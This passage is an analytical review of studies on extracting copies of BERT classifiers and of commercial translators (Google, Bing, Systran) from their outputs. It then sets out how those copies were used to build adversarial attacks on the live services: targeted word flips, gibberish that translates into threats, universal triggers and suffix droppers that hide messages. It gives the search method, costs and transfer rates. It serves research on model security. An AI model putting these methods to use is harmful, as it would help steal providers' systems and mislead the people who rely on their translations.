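The random strings beat the real sentences in every column. Some of that advantage came from the vocabulary, because copies trained on random premises from the WikiText-103 vocabulary scored 74.6% when each hypothesis was its premise with three words replaced. Grammatical premises therefore raised the MNLI score by only a point or two, while the right relation between premise and hypothesis raised it by more than twenty.

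The form of the query mattered on SQuAD too. Adding an opening question word and a question mark, which gave the RANDOM copy eight points, also raised the WIKI copy from 81.7 to 86.1 F1. This is probably because the answer to a real question depends heavily on its opening word, since the answer to a "who" question is a person and the answer to a "when" question is a date. Without such words in the queries, the copier gets no examples of how the victim responds to them. The source of the passages made almost no difference. With scrambled questions of the usual form, the copy's exact match was 78.1% when the queries used SQuAD's own paragraphs and 77.1% when they used other Wikipedia paragraphs.

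These rules could not replace pretraining. QANet, which was not pretrained, reached only 55.9 F1 when trained on RANDOM queries that followed all the rules. BERT-large did about as badly, at 52.8 F1, when its queries did not follow them. A copier evidently needed both a pretrained model and suitable queries to get near 80 F1.

Sentiment classification needs a different explanation, because its queries followed no special rule and random words still worked well. In this task, individual words may carry most of the signal. If the average query had 20 words, each of the 10,000 words in the list would appear about 135 times across the 67,349 queries, giving the copier many chances to learn which words push the victim's answer towards positive or negative.

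Random words also differ from the random pixels researchers had tried on image classifiers, because a word, unlike a single pixel, keeps some meaning in any order. Krishna and colleagues point to earlier failures on deep image networks, which tended to give most noise images the same label. Krishna and Papernot suggest that the closest equivalent for images would be a picture assembled from small patches of real photographs, which might work better than noise.

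Neither pretraining nor the rules explain why Keskar and colleagues' attack failed when its queries were made of words from COVID-19 research papers. Perhaps the victim model gave nearly all of those strings the same label, as the image networks did with noise.

### What the answers to nonsense contain

A random query has no correct answer, so it's not obvious what a copied model can learn from the victim's answer. To investigate this, Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in their random seed. All five scored between 90 and 90.5 F1. The researchers then compared the five models' answers.

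| Questions | Average agreement between victims (F1) |
|---|---|
| SQuAD training questions | 96.9 |
| SQuAD test questions | 90.4 |
| WIKI queries | 53.0 |
| RANDOM queries | 41.2 |

A victim model's answers to nonsense questions depend largely on chance in its training. Another training run of the same program would often have produced a model that picked a different stretch of text. A copy trained on these answers therefore picks up some behavior common to any good SQuAD model and some specific to this victim.

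Queries seem to be most useful when the victim models agree on the answer. Krishna and colleagues ranked a large pool of queries by how well the five victims agreed, then trained copies on queries from the top and bottom of the ranking. Copies trained on high-agreement queries consistently beat those trained on the same number of randomly chosen or low-agreement queries, and the difference was largest for small training sets. The low-agreement answers may act like wrong labels, which a copy can only memorise.

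The copies' behaviour fits this reading. On new RANDOM queries, a copy trained on RANDOM queries agreed with its victim at 50.5 F1, only about nine points more than two independently trained victims agreed with each other. For WIKI queries, the figure was 59.2 F1, about six points above the agreement between victims. The copies seem to have learned mostly how to answer SQuAD questions in general and rather little about their particular victim's quirks.

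Krishna and Papernot suggest that victims agree on a query when it is close to real data. That may be right, but the experiment would give the same result if agreement only picked out the less noisy labels. They also note that selecting queries by agreement isn't a practical attack, since it requires several versions of the victim and a large pool of answers the copier has already paid for.

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether the high-agreement queries happened to make sense. They collected human answers to twenty WIKI queries and twenty RANDOM queries on which all five victims agreed, along with twenty real SQuAD questions. Three graduate students answered each set. They gave exactly the victims' answer to 23% of the WIKI queries and 22% of the RANDOM ones, and matched the reference answer on 77% of the real questions.

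The samples were small, with each question worth five percentage points of an annotator's score, but the contrast with real questions is large. Average agreement between annotators was 93.3 F1 on real questions, 45.3 on the WIKI queries and 29.9 on the RANDOM ones, so many of the nonsense queries had no answer that people agreed on. Five separately trained models still gave the same answer to each, which suggests that they had learned regularities from SQuAD that people don't use or can't recognise in such text.

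In interviews, the annotators said they had coped by looking for words that the question shared with the paragraph and choosing a name or other entity nearby. This trick accounts for some of the victim models' answers, and it resembles a shortcut that other researchers had already found in BERT.

### Shallow cues in the benchmarks

A model can do well on a standard test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, showed this for models trained on MNLI. They suspected that such models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made from its own words. This shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor".

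Little in MNLI discourages this word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. They therefore built a harder test called HANS, in which the shortcut or a narrower version of it gives the right answer on half of the examples and the wrong answer on the other half. BERT-base scored 84.1% on MNLI. On HANS, it was nearly perfect on the first half and far below chance on the second. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT got every example wrong.

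The victim's answers to shuffled premises and unrelated sentences fit the same shortcut, as Krishna and colleagues point out. Replacing three words produces queries between these extremes, where the answer depends on which words changed. Such queries are well suited to conveying a rule about shared words but can convey very little about subjects and objects, because a random string has neither.

A model can reach most of the RANDOM copy's accuracy on MNLI using word cues alone. One of the older models that McCoy and colleagues tested ignores word order completely, and it scored 72.4% after training on the real data. The RANDOM copy scored 76.3% and its victim 85.8%. The comparison is rough because the scores come from slightly different test sets, but the copy may well have learned the victim's word cues and missed much of what the victim does beyond them.

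BoolQ fits this pattern, since most of its questions need inference and the copy learned nothing from random words. The victim model was also weak on BoolQ, however, which may also explain the failure.

Shallow cues can't be the main explanation for SQuAD. If they were enough, QANet should have learned them from the same queries, but its score fell to 55.9 F1. The annotators' word matching also reproduced less than a quarter of the answers on which all five victims agreed.

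Krishna and colleagues tested their copies only on the standard examples, not on HANS. An ordinary copy's HANS results would be hard to interpret, because the victim would fail, and a copy that fails in the same way is faithful. A better experiment would start with a victim that does very well on HANS, such as the BERT model that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like pairs. If someone copied that model with random words and the copy fell back on word overlap, that would show that the queries convey the shortcut but not the grammar.

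### Drift towards the teacher

The remaining explanation comes from work on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025. In their best-known experiment, a language model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers. A second model trains on those numbers and starts to prefer owls too, although the numbers have nothing to do with birds.

A similar effect appears in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) recounts an experiment in which the teacher had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra ones with no task. A student trained only to match the three extra outputs classified more than 50% of real digits correctly, where guessing gives 10%. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the standard version of this experiment uses synthetic training inputs,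 such as pure random noise. Learning to classify digits from noise looks a lot like learning to judge film reviews from random words.

Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem to explain it, which *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates. If a student and teacher start with identical parameters and the teacher's parameters then change slightly, the student's first training step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student's parameters partly in the same direction. This holds for any inputs on which the teacher's outputs have changed.

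The argument is short. Let Δ be the teacher's move away from the shared starting point, and let J be the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's move is

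Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is a squared length and so cannot be negative. The inputs affect J but not the sign of the result.

The theorem covers one training step close to the starting point, while real training takes thousands. Zhang and Chen found in small networks that a student's performance first rises and then falls as the teacher moves further from the start. BERT meets the theorem's condition only in part, because the two task layers start from different random values.

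A copy does not need to share the victim's starting point. XLNet shares no parameters with the BERT victim, yet the XLNet copy beat the BERT copy with both kinds of query. Because XLNet is a stronger model, it is fairer to compare its lead in copying with its lead on real data, which was 2.2 points. Its lead was 3.1 points with WIKI queries and 1.8 with RANDOM ones. The lack of a shared start therefore lowered its score by at most a fraction of a point, if at all, which is less than the difference between two runs of the same victim.

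The theory also predicts the wrong ranking of queries for BERT. Li and colleagues report that noise works better than structured data in the digit experiments, and argue that this is because noise activates all parts of the network. In the BERT experiments, real Wikipedia text beat random words on every task where both produced a working copy.

The pairings of BERT-large and BERT-base support the idea more. A BERT-base copier did 3.2 points better on MNLI and 1.8 points better on SQuAD when the victim was BERT-base than when it was the stronger BERT-large. A shared starting point would explain this, but so would the simpler possibility that a small model can more easily imitate another of the same size and design.

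Later studies of language models disagree about how much a shared starting point matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires it. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between models with different starting values, training data and designs.

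Tang and colleagues found that when student models trained on a teacher's number sequences, the teacher's preference for an animal transferred much more weakly between different models. With a shared base model, 97% of student runs ended with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control run, and the median gain among those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting values and the order of their training data, only 19% of runs exceeded every control run, with a median gain of 0.8 points. When students trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead, a shared base model gave no consistent advantage.

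Studies also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only with LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model. The disagreement matters for the BERT copies because Krishna and colleagues also trained all the parameters.

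Even where subliminal learning works, it seems too weak to account for the BERT results. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's unrelated word lists and answers to general instructions. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. The predictions of a student that saw the teacher's next-word probabilities explained 38%. A student that saw only the words the teacher chose learned the answer format, but its predictions explained none of the variation. The copies of BERT, by contrast, hardly needed the victim's probabilities.

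## Copying the translation systems of Google, Bing and Systran

A translation system seems much harder to copy than a classifier because it has to write a whole sentence. A sentiment model picks one of two labels, while a translation model builds its answer from word pieces (words or fragments of words). Wallace and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,768 pieces for English and German, so a 20-piece sentence is one of about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences. Almost all of these are nonsense, but the copier still has to learn which of the sensible ones the victim would choose. With the live systems, the copier also knew nothing about the victim's design or training data and saw no probabilities.

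The copies came within one BLEU point of the commercial systems on every test. Unlike the copies of BERT, they did not start from a pretrained model. They learned only from those systems' translations of real sentences, and Wallace and colleagues did not try querying with random words.

### Learning from finished sentences

A translation system produces its output one piece at a time. The probability it gives to a German sentence t, for an English sentence s, is a product:

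q(t | s) = q(t₁ | s) × q(t₂ | s, t₁) × q(t₃ | s, t₁, t₂) × …

A developer who distils their own system can train the student on the probabilities of every possible piece at each step, but a customer receives only the finished sentence, ŷ. The copier therefore adjusts the copy's own probabilities, p, to make

−log p(ŷ | s)

as small as possible on average over all queries, which means making the victim's sentence as likely as possible.

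Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had already proposed this for developers who wanted to shrink their own translation systems. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible sentence, but there are far too many to add up, so they kept only the teacher's best one. Although that sentence carried on average just 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in their English–German experiments, training on it worked better than training on the word-by-word probabilities. From Thai to English, it worked about as well. A student with two layers of 500 units roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000.

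The missing probabilities therefore handicap the copier less than one might expect. The length of the answer also helps, because a translation of 20 pieces gives the copier 20 of the victim model's predictions, each based in part on the pieces before it, while a sentiment label gives only one.

Kim and Rush, however, had their own teacher model and used it to translate the sentences it was trained on. Before copying the live services, Wallace and colleagues experimented on their own translation models to test how much worse a copy is when the copier has to send other sentences.

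### Simulated victims

The simulated victims translated German into English and were trained on TED talks with human translations. The main victim was a Transformer, the same type of network as BERT. Wallace and colleagues copied it under four conditions. In the first, the copy had the same design as the victim and used the same source sentences. In the second, the source sentences came from the European Parliament instead of TED talks. In the third, the copy was a convolutional network (an older design that combines each word with its neighbours) instead of a Transformer. The fourth combined both changes. The researchers also used a Transformer to copy a convolutional victim.

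The table gives BLEU scores on TED talks and on news, which was out of domain for the victim systems. The last column gives inter-system BLEU, which measures how similar the copy's translations are to the victim's.

| Model | Amount of training data | TED talks | News | Similarity to victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer victim | 1× | 34.6 | 19.8 | – |
| Copy, same design and data | 1× | 34.4 | 19.9 | 69.7 |
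| Copy, different data | 3× | 33.9 | 19.3 | 67.7 |
| Copy, different design | 1× | 34.2 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| Copy, different design and data | 3× | 33.8 | 18.9 | 63.2 |
| Convolutional victim | 1× | 34.3 | 19.2 | – |
| Transformer copy of it | 1× | 34.2 | 19.3 | 69.7 |

Even the copier whose design and data both differed from the original system's lost only 0.8 points on TED talks. The change of design had little effect, as Wallace and colleagues had expected from earlier work on distillation. The new finding was that a system trained on TED talks can translate parliamentary speeches well enough for a copier to learn from its translations. Copying this way took three times as many sentences, and the learning curves show that the copy trained on parliamentary text improved more slowly.

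Any two good systems will produce some of the same phrases, so the similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Wallace and colleagues trained two Transformers on the same human translations with different random seeds, and these scored 62.1 against each other. The closest copies scored 69.7 against their victims. (The paper's text gives the highest value as 70.5, but that figure is not in its table.) A copy can therefore resemble its victim more closely than a second model trained on the victim's data does.

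This was barely true when both the design and the data differed. That copy's similarity of 63.2 is only 1.1 points above the comparison value, although it translated almost as well as the others. It had learned to translate TED talks from the victim but picked up less of the victim's wording. The small gap probably understates the victim's influence a little, because the comparison value comes from a second Transformer. A convolutional network trained on human translations of parliamentary speeches would probably have resembled the victim less, but Wallace and colleagues did not train one.

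### Why machine translations are easier to learn from

When the copy was trained on the same German sentences as the victim, it learned faster than the victim had. The two models had the same design and differed only in that the victim learned from human translations and the copy from the victim's. The victim's translations worked better as training data, at least early in training, even though they were presumably worse than the human ones.

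The likely reason is that people translate the same thing in different ways. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) gives the example of "Thank you", which can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. A model trained on human translations has to divide its probability between them. A trained system always produces the same one, so a model trained on its output has less to learn.

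Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, measured this variation. If translators render a word x as y with probability p(y | x), the entropy of x is

H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x),

where the sum runs over all the translations y. A word that always gets the same translation has an entropy of zero, and one that translators split evenly between two options has an entropy of log 2. Zhou and colleagues averaged this over the vocabulary to get a single figure for a whole set of translations.

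To exaggerate the problem, they trained a teacher on English sentences from the European Parliament with human translations into German, Spanish and French, and no indication of which language to use. The average entropy of this mixture was 3.67. When the trained teacher translated the same English sentences, the entropy of its output was 2.64, lower than for the human translations into any one of the three languages (2.81 to 3.12). The teacher evidently used one language for most sentences and worded its translations more consistently than the human translators did.

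Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence*, separated two effects in German and English. Machine translations use a less varied vocabulary and rearrange the word order less than human translations. Both effects made it easier for a student model to learn which source word corresponds to which word in the translation.

Zhou, Xu and their colleagues studied student models that predict every word of a sentence at once, and such models suffer most from inconsistent training data. The copies in Wallace and colleagues' study predict one piece at a time, so the benefit may be smaller, though it probably doesn't disappear. Kim and Rush's students also predicted one piece at a time, and the best one scored 1.7 BLEU points higher than a student trained without distillation. The lead was 4.2 points when both had to choose the most likely piece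 at each step.

The drawback of this consistency is that a copy learns the victim's narrower range of expression along with its mistakes. The simulated copy learned faster but still finished 0.2 points below its victim on TED talks.

### The live systems

For the live attacks, Wallace and colleagues took the English half (4,468,840 sentences) of a public collection prepared for a 2014 translation competition. They had Google, Microsoft's Bing and the translation company Systran each translate all the sentences into German, then trained a separate large Transformer on each system's translations.

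The collection also contains human translations, and a commercial system trained on them would have been unusually easy to copy. The competition's rules forbid commercial use of the data, and Wallace and colleagues also checked whether any of the three systems had trained on it. A system trained on these sentences should translate them much better than the competition's test sentences, and none of the three did.

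The next table shows BLEU scores for the originals and copies on news, which resembled the queries, and on TED talks, which did not.

| System | News, original | News, copy | TED, original | TED, copy | Similarity on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

The copies scored at most 0.5 points below the original systems on news and 0.9 points below on TED talks. All three copies had the same design and were trained on the same English sentences, so the differences between them come almost entirely from the original systems' translations. Systran was about as good as Google on TED talks but more than four points worse on news, and its copy showed the same pattern.

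One test sentence, which describes the photon as "an extraordinarily banal boson", shows how specific the resemblance can be. Systran and its copy both translated "boson" as "Sohn", the German for "son", and spelled "photon" as "Foton". Bing and its copy both left "messenger" in English. Google's copy differed from Google in only two words, writing "das" for "dem" each time. But the Systran copy also made a mistake that Systran didn't, running two German phrases for "thanks to" together into an ungrammatical sentence. Wallace and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it can't show how often copies repeat the original systems' errors.

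The similarity scores of 65.6 to 69.0 are harder to interpret than the simulated ones because the comparison value of 62.1 comes from a different language direction, different test sentences and smaller models. The similarity between Google's and Bing's own translations would be a better comparison, but the study does not report it. If that score were around 60, the copies would clearly have learned features specific to the systems they imitated, but if it were 66, the copies' scores would be little evidence that they had. This matters because Wallace and colleagues went on to use the copies to attack the originals.

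### Nepali to English

English–German is among the easiest language pairs to build a translation system for, because so many translations are freely available. Wallace and colleagues therefore also copied Google's system for translating Nepali into English, a pair that Bing and Systran either didn't offer or translated poorly. They queried it with about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and two million from a general web crawl.

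On a Nepali–English test, Google scored 22.1 BLEU and the copy 22.0. Wallace and colleagues compare this with 15.1 for the best public system, which suggests that copying gave access to a system no outsider could have built. The 15.1 figure comes from Guzmán, Chen and colleagues (2019), who introduced the test in *The FLORES Evaluation Datasets for Low-Resource Machine Translation*. Public Nepali–English data was scarce and mostly came from the manuals of free software. A model trained on that data alone scored 7.6. The system that scored 15.1 was also trained on English text that another model had translated into Nepali.

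But the same results from Guzmán and colleagues include a better system that also used Hindi, which is closely related to Nepali and has far more public data. That system scored 21.5, so Google's lead over public research was 0.6 points rather than 7.0. The Nepali experiment still shows that a copier can match a commercial system in a language with little public data, but it is weaker evidence that copying was the only way to do so.

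The choice of queries may also partly explain the near-perfect match. Guzmán and colleagues built their test from Wikipedia, and about half of its sentences were originally Nepali. Anyone who sends Google 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia may well include some of those, and would then train the copy on Google's translations of test sentences. Wallace and colleagues do not mention removing any overlap. Overlap would push the copy's score towards Google's, though the effect is probably small because there were over two million queries in total.

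### What the translations cost

Wallace and colleagues estimate the price of the English–German queries in three ways. They found no public price for Systran.

| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google's API | 640,654,771 characters, less 500,000 free, at $20 per million | $12,803 |
| Bing's API | One month's subscription for up to a billion characters | $6,000 |
| A free translation web page | 4,468,840 sentences at 5 seconds each, or 6,207 machine-hours at $0.0016 | $10 |

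The Bing subscription would have left 359,345,229 characters unused, enough to send more than half the collection again. The study gives no estimate for Nepali. If the 2.1 million Nepali sentences averaged 100 characters, Google would have charged about $4,200.

The $10 figure needs the most caution because it assumes that a program can type sentences into the provider's public web page and collect the answers, millions of times, without interruption. This would take one machine about eight and a half months, or a hundred machines about two and a half days. Wallace and colleagues point out that many of these pages had no limit on the number of requests, so the assumption was not absurd in 2020. But a provider could start blocking addresses or testing whether visitors are human at any time, and the calculation doesn't allow for either. Even if collection took ten times as long, it would cost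 only $100, so the money matters less than whether the provider notices.

All three estimates leave out the cost of training the copy. Wallace and colleagues used specialised processors that Google supplied through a programme for researchers. Other work indicates the usual cost. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Edunov and colleagues trained the same type of large Transformer on 4.5 million sentence pairs in 85 minutes, using 128 graphics processors. That is about 181 processor-hours, or some $540 at an assumed $3 an hour. The original version, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), took three and a half days on eight older processors, or 672 processor-hours. Training therefore adds little to the API prices, but it would raise the cost of the $10 copy to several hundred dollars.

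Like the estimates for BERT, these omit staff time and failed attempts. They also omit the cost of running the finished system for customers, and each covers only one language direction. Google charges separately for each target language, so translating the same collection into ten languages would have cost about $128,000 at the list price.

Prices have hardly changed since. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* still listed $20 per million characters in August 2026, with the first 500,000 free each month, so the same queries would again cost $12,803. Microsoft announced in *Azure AI Translator S2-S4 billing instances will be retired* (2023) that it would retire the $6,000 subscription on 1 October 2026, and told customers to move by then to plans that commit them to a volume in advance. Microsoft's *Deploy an Azure AI Translator resource* lists a pay-as-you-go rate of $10 per million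 characters, at which the same queries would cost $6,407.

The machine translations cost money, while human translations of the same sentences were free. Ott and colleagues' model, trained on much the same collection with its human translations, scored 29.3 BLEU on the same news test. The copies of Bing and Google scored two to three points higher, at 32.4 and 31.5, but the copy of Systran scored lower, at 27.6. Ott and colleagues reached only 29.8 when they added about 140 million sentence pairs from the web. The scores come from separate studies, and small differences in how each prepared the text can shift BLEU slightly. Still, 4.5 million translations from a good commercial system appear to have been more useful than a much larger quantity of public data.

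### Equal scores and equal quality

BLEU is good at telling strong systems from weak ones but much less reliable for systems that are similar in quality. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) compared BLEU with human ratings of 22 English–German systems from a 2019 competition. The correlation was 0.97, but it fell to 0.81 without two very poor systems that any measure would have put last. They conclude that automatic scores can't replace human evaluation.

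The copies and the originals differ by so few BLEU points that the scores may not show which system translates better. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) examined 203 pairs of systems in which people clearly preferred one system but the other had the higher BLEU score. The median gap in those pairs was 1.3 points, larger than the gap between any copy and its original. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) estimates that even a two-point lead matches human judgement only 77.2% of the time. Readers could therefore find a copy that scores half a point below Bing as good as Bing, or noticeably worse.

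Those findings come mostly from systems that different teams built independently. A copy produces many of the same phrases as the system it imitates, and BLEU may be more reliable when translations differ less. Nobody seems to have tested this on copies.

The copy scored lower than the live system in all seven comparisons, six for German and one for Nepali. The direction of these gaps is more informative than their size. Wallace and colleagues report a single score for each copy on each test, with no repeated runs or significance tests. The seven results are also not independent, because the two German tests used the same three copies. They still suggest that the copies translated slightly worse than the originals, as expected of models trained on another system's output.

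BLEU gives no extra weight to serious errors. Translating "boson" as "Sohn" lowers a system's score about as much as a harmless synonym would, but it turns a sentence about physics into nonsense. A copy could match its victim's score while making such errors more often, if it did slightly better on ordinary phrases. The test sets, news and TED talks, are also fairly clean text. Customers also send misspelled messages, product codes and legal clauses, and neither test shows how well the copies would translate those.

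The scores rule out a large loss of quality on news and talks, which might have been enough for a competitor who wanted a usable German system. Claiming equal quality would have required bilingual readers to compare both translations without knowing which was which. Wallace and colleagues did not run such a comparison, and they deleted the copies and the collected translations after their experiments.

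## Using a copy to attack the original service

Wallace and colleagues used their copies of Google's, Bing's and Systran's translation systems to find inputs that the originals would mistranslate, then deleted the copies. An adversarial example is an input altered or built to make a model go wrong. Mistranslations can do harm. In one case they cite, a person was arrested after Facebook's system translated "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them". In another, Google drew criticism for translating "sad" as "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China. People found those errors by accident, but an attacker with a copy can search for others systematically.

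Finding an altered input that causes an error is much easier on a copy because its owner can compute gradients. A gradient shows, for each number that goes into a model, whether raising it slightly would make a chosen output more or less likely. A customer of the live system can't compute gradients, and if an altered input fails to cause an error, the returned sentence doesn't show whether the input came close.

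The attack then depends on errors transferring from the copy to the original. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, and probably do so more often when the models are more alike, which is why agreement between the copy and the original matters so much to an attacker.

### Finding a word to replace

A translation model first converts each token (a word or word piece) into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that gets smaller as the copy's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. For the token at position i, Wallace and colleagues pick the replacement by this rule:

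arg min over e′ in V of e′ᵀ ∇L,

where L is the attacker's loss and ∇L is its gradient with respect to eᵢ, the embedding of the token now at position i. The gradient is a list of the same length as eᵢ, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when the matching number in eᵢ rises. V is the set of embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, and e′ is one candidate from it. The expression e′ᵀ∇L is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. "Arg min" means the candidate for which this sum is smallest.

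The rule comes from a linear approximation of the loss. Replacing eᵢ with e′ changes the loss by roughly (e′ − eᵢ)ᵀ∇L. The eᵢ term is the same for every candidate, so it can be left out without changing the ranking.

In a toy example with invented numbers, embeddings have two entries and the vocabulary has four tokens. The sentence contains the number 100, and the attacker wants the copy to mistranslate it. The gradient at that position is (2, −1) and the current loss is 2.5.

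| Token | Embedding | Dot product with gradient | Loss when tried on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (current) | (1, 2) | 0 | 2.5 |
| 90 | (2, 1) | 3 | not tried |
| 102 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.4 |
| river | (−1, 0) | −2 | 3.1 |

The formula alone would choose "river", which actually increases the loss. A straight-line estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large change. Wallace and colleagues therefore take the 50 tokens with the smallest dot products, run the copy on each, and keep the one with the lowest actual loss. In the toy example, checking the best two finds "102". They report that checking at least ten or so was critical for strong results.

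They repeat this at every position, make the single best replacement in the sentence, and start again. A 15-token sentence requires up to 750 trial runs per replacement. Without the gradient, an attacker would have to try all 32,768 tokens in all 15 places, or 491,520 combinations. These runs take only computing time on the attacker's own copy. On Google's API, 750 trials with an 80-character sentence would cost about $1.20 for each word replaced, and the API would not return the probabilities needed to compare them.

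### Four attacks on live translators

Wallace and colleagues used this search for four purposes, each with its own loss. In the table, p is the probability that the copy assigns to a word or a translation.

| Attack | Aim | Tokens the search may change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | One chosen word comes out as another | Those of an ordinary sentence | −log p(wrong word), at the position of the right one |
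| Malicious nonsense | Gibberish comes out as an offensive or threatening sentence | Those of a sentence with that meaning | −log p(original translation) |
| Universal trigger | A phrase spoils the translation of any sentence it follows | Seven added tokens | log p(original translation) |
| Suffix dropper | A phrase and any text after it vanish from the translation | Seven added tokens | −log p(original translation) |

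A targeted flip ends as soon as the wrong word appears, whereas the nonsense attack tries to keep the translation unchanged. It starts from a sentence such as a threat and replaces tokens until one more replacement would change the output. The resulting English input is gibberish, but its German translation is a fluent threat. An ordinary paraphrase of the threat could also preserve the translation, but the search rarely produced one.

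The trigger and the suffix dropper are phrases that have to work on sentences the attacker has never seen, so Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradient over a batch of sentences before choosing each token. The trigger changes the translation as much as possible, while the suffix dropper leaves it unchanged, as if the sentence had ended before the added phrase.

In the best-known example, Google's system translated "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" into German and kept the temperature as 100°F. Changing the input to 102°F produced a translation with 22°C, which is about 72°F, instead of the correct 39°C or so. The edited sentence would not look odd to the person who wrote it. In another example, an edit made Systran describe someone who felt grey about Hong Kong joining China as happy about it.

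Wallace and colleagues picked the sentences for these examples by hand. To measure how often the attacks worked, they took 200 news sentences whose German translations contained a word with a listed antonym, and tried to make the translation use the antonym instead. They barred the search from inserting the antonym or its synonyms into the input. They used the same sentences for the nonsense attack.

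| Attack and system | Worked on the copy | Input tokens changed | Transferred to the live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip, Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% |
| Flip, Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% |
| Flip, Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| Nonsense, Google | 88.0% | 34.3% | 17.5% |
| Nonsense, Bing | 90.5% | 29.2% | 14.5% |
| Nonsense, Systran | 91.0% | 37.4% | 11.0% |

Most attacks that fooled a copy failed on the live system. An attacker can tolerate many failures, because testing a finished attack takes one query. At a transfer rate of 12%, about one attempt in eight succeeds, and the attacker can discard the rest.

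The nonsense figures measure how often about a third of the tokens in a sentence could be replaced without changing its translation. The 200 sentences were ordinary news, so the figures don't measure how often the attack produces something offensive, for which there are only examples. Many of the inputs may also have been partly readable, since two-thirds of their tokens were left in place.

The rates in the transfer column also don't seem to match their stated definition. Wallace and colleagues define the rate as the share of attacks successful on the copy that also succeed on the live system. For flips on Google, 175 attacks succeeded on the copy, but no whole number out of 175 gives 22.0%. All six rates are multiples of half a percent, as they would be if they were shares of all 200 sentences. If so, the rates under the stated definition are slightly higher, at about 25% for flips on Google.

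The two universal attacks required more computing and some checking by hand, so Wallace and colleagues measured each on only one system. They tested the trigger on Systran, comparing its translations of the 200 sentences with and without the added phrase. The similarity was 5.46 BLEU, which means the two sets of translations had almost nothing in common. When they added seven random tokens instead, the similarity was 62.2 in one test and 58.8 in another, so the damage came from the particular phrase and not just from having extra text at the end of the sentence.

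The test of the suffix dropper combined ten encyclopaedic openings with ten endings that resembled secret messages, such as "the revolution begins at 6pm", and put the phrase between them. In 76 of the 100 combinations, Bing's German translation dropped both the phrase and the ending, or left only punctuation in their place. Someone reading only the German would not know the message was there. Because the combinations reused the same ten endings, the result for other texts could be quite different.

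### How much the copy contributed

Some of these attacks might have worked without a copy, because any two translation systems trained on similar text may share weaknesses. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained a model of the same large Transformer design on the public dataset their English queries came from, using its human translations instead of Google's. Attacks built on that model transferred to Google 8.8% of the time.

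They describe this as about half the copy's rate but don't say which attack they used. "About half" fits the nonsense attack, where the copy's rate was 17.5%. If they used flips, the copy's rate of 22.0% would be two and a half times as high. Either comparison is good because the two models had the same design and used the same English sentences, but learned from different translations. Roughly half or more of the copy's successes therefore seem to depend on what it learned from Google. The exact proportion is uncertain because each rate comes from one model and probably from fewer than 50 successful attacks.

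In the simulated systems, with no defence in place, nonsense attacks built on a copy transferred to its victim 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two Transformers trained on separate halves of the same data. Wallace and colleagues call the second figure a very rough baseline. It probably exaggerates the benefit of copying, because each of the two models had only half the data and shared none of it with the other. The simulated copy had the same design and source sentences as its victim, which may be why its attacks transferred two to three times as often as those on the live systems.

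### Typing errors that fool copied classifiers

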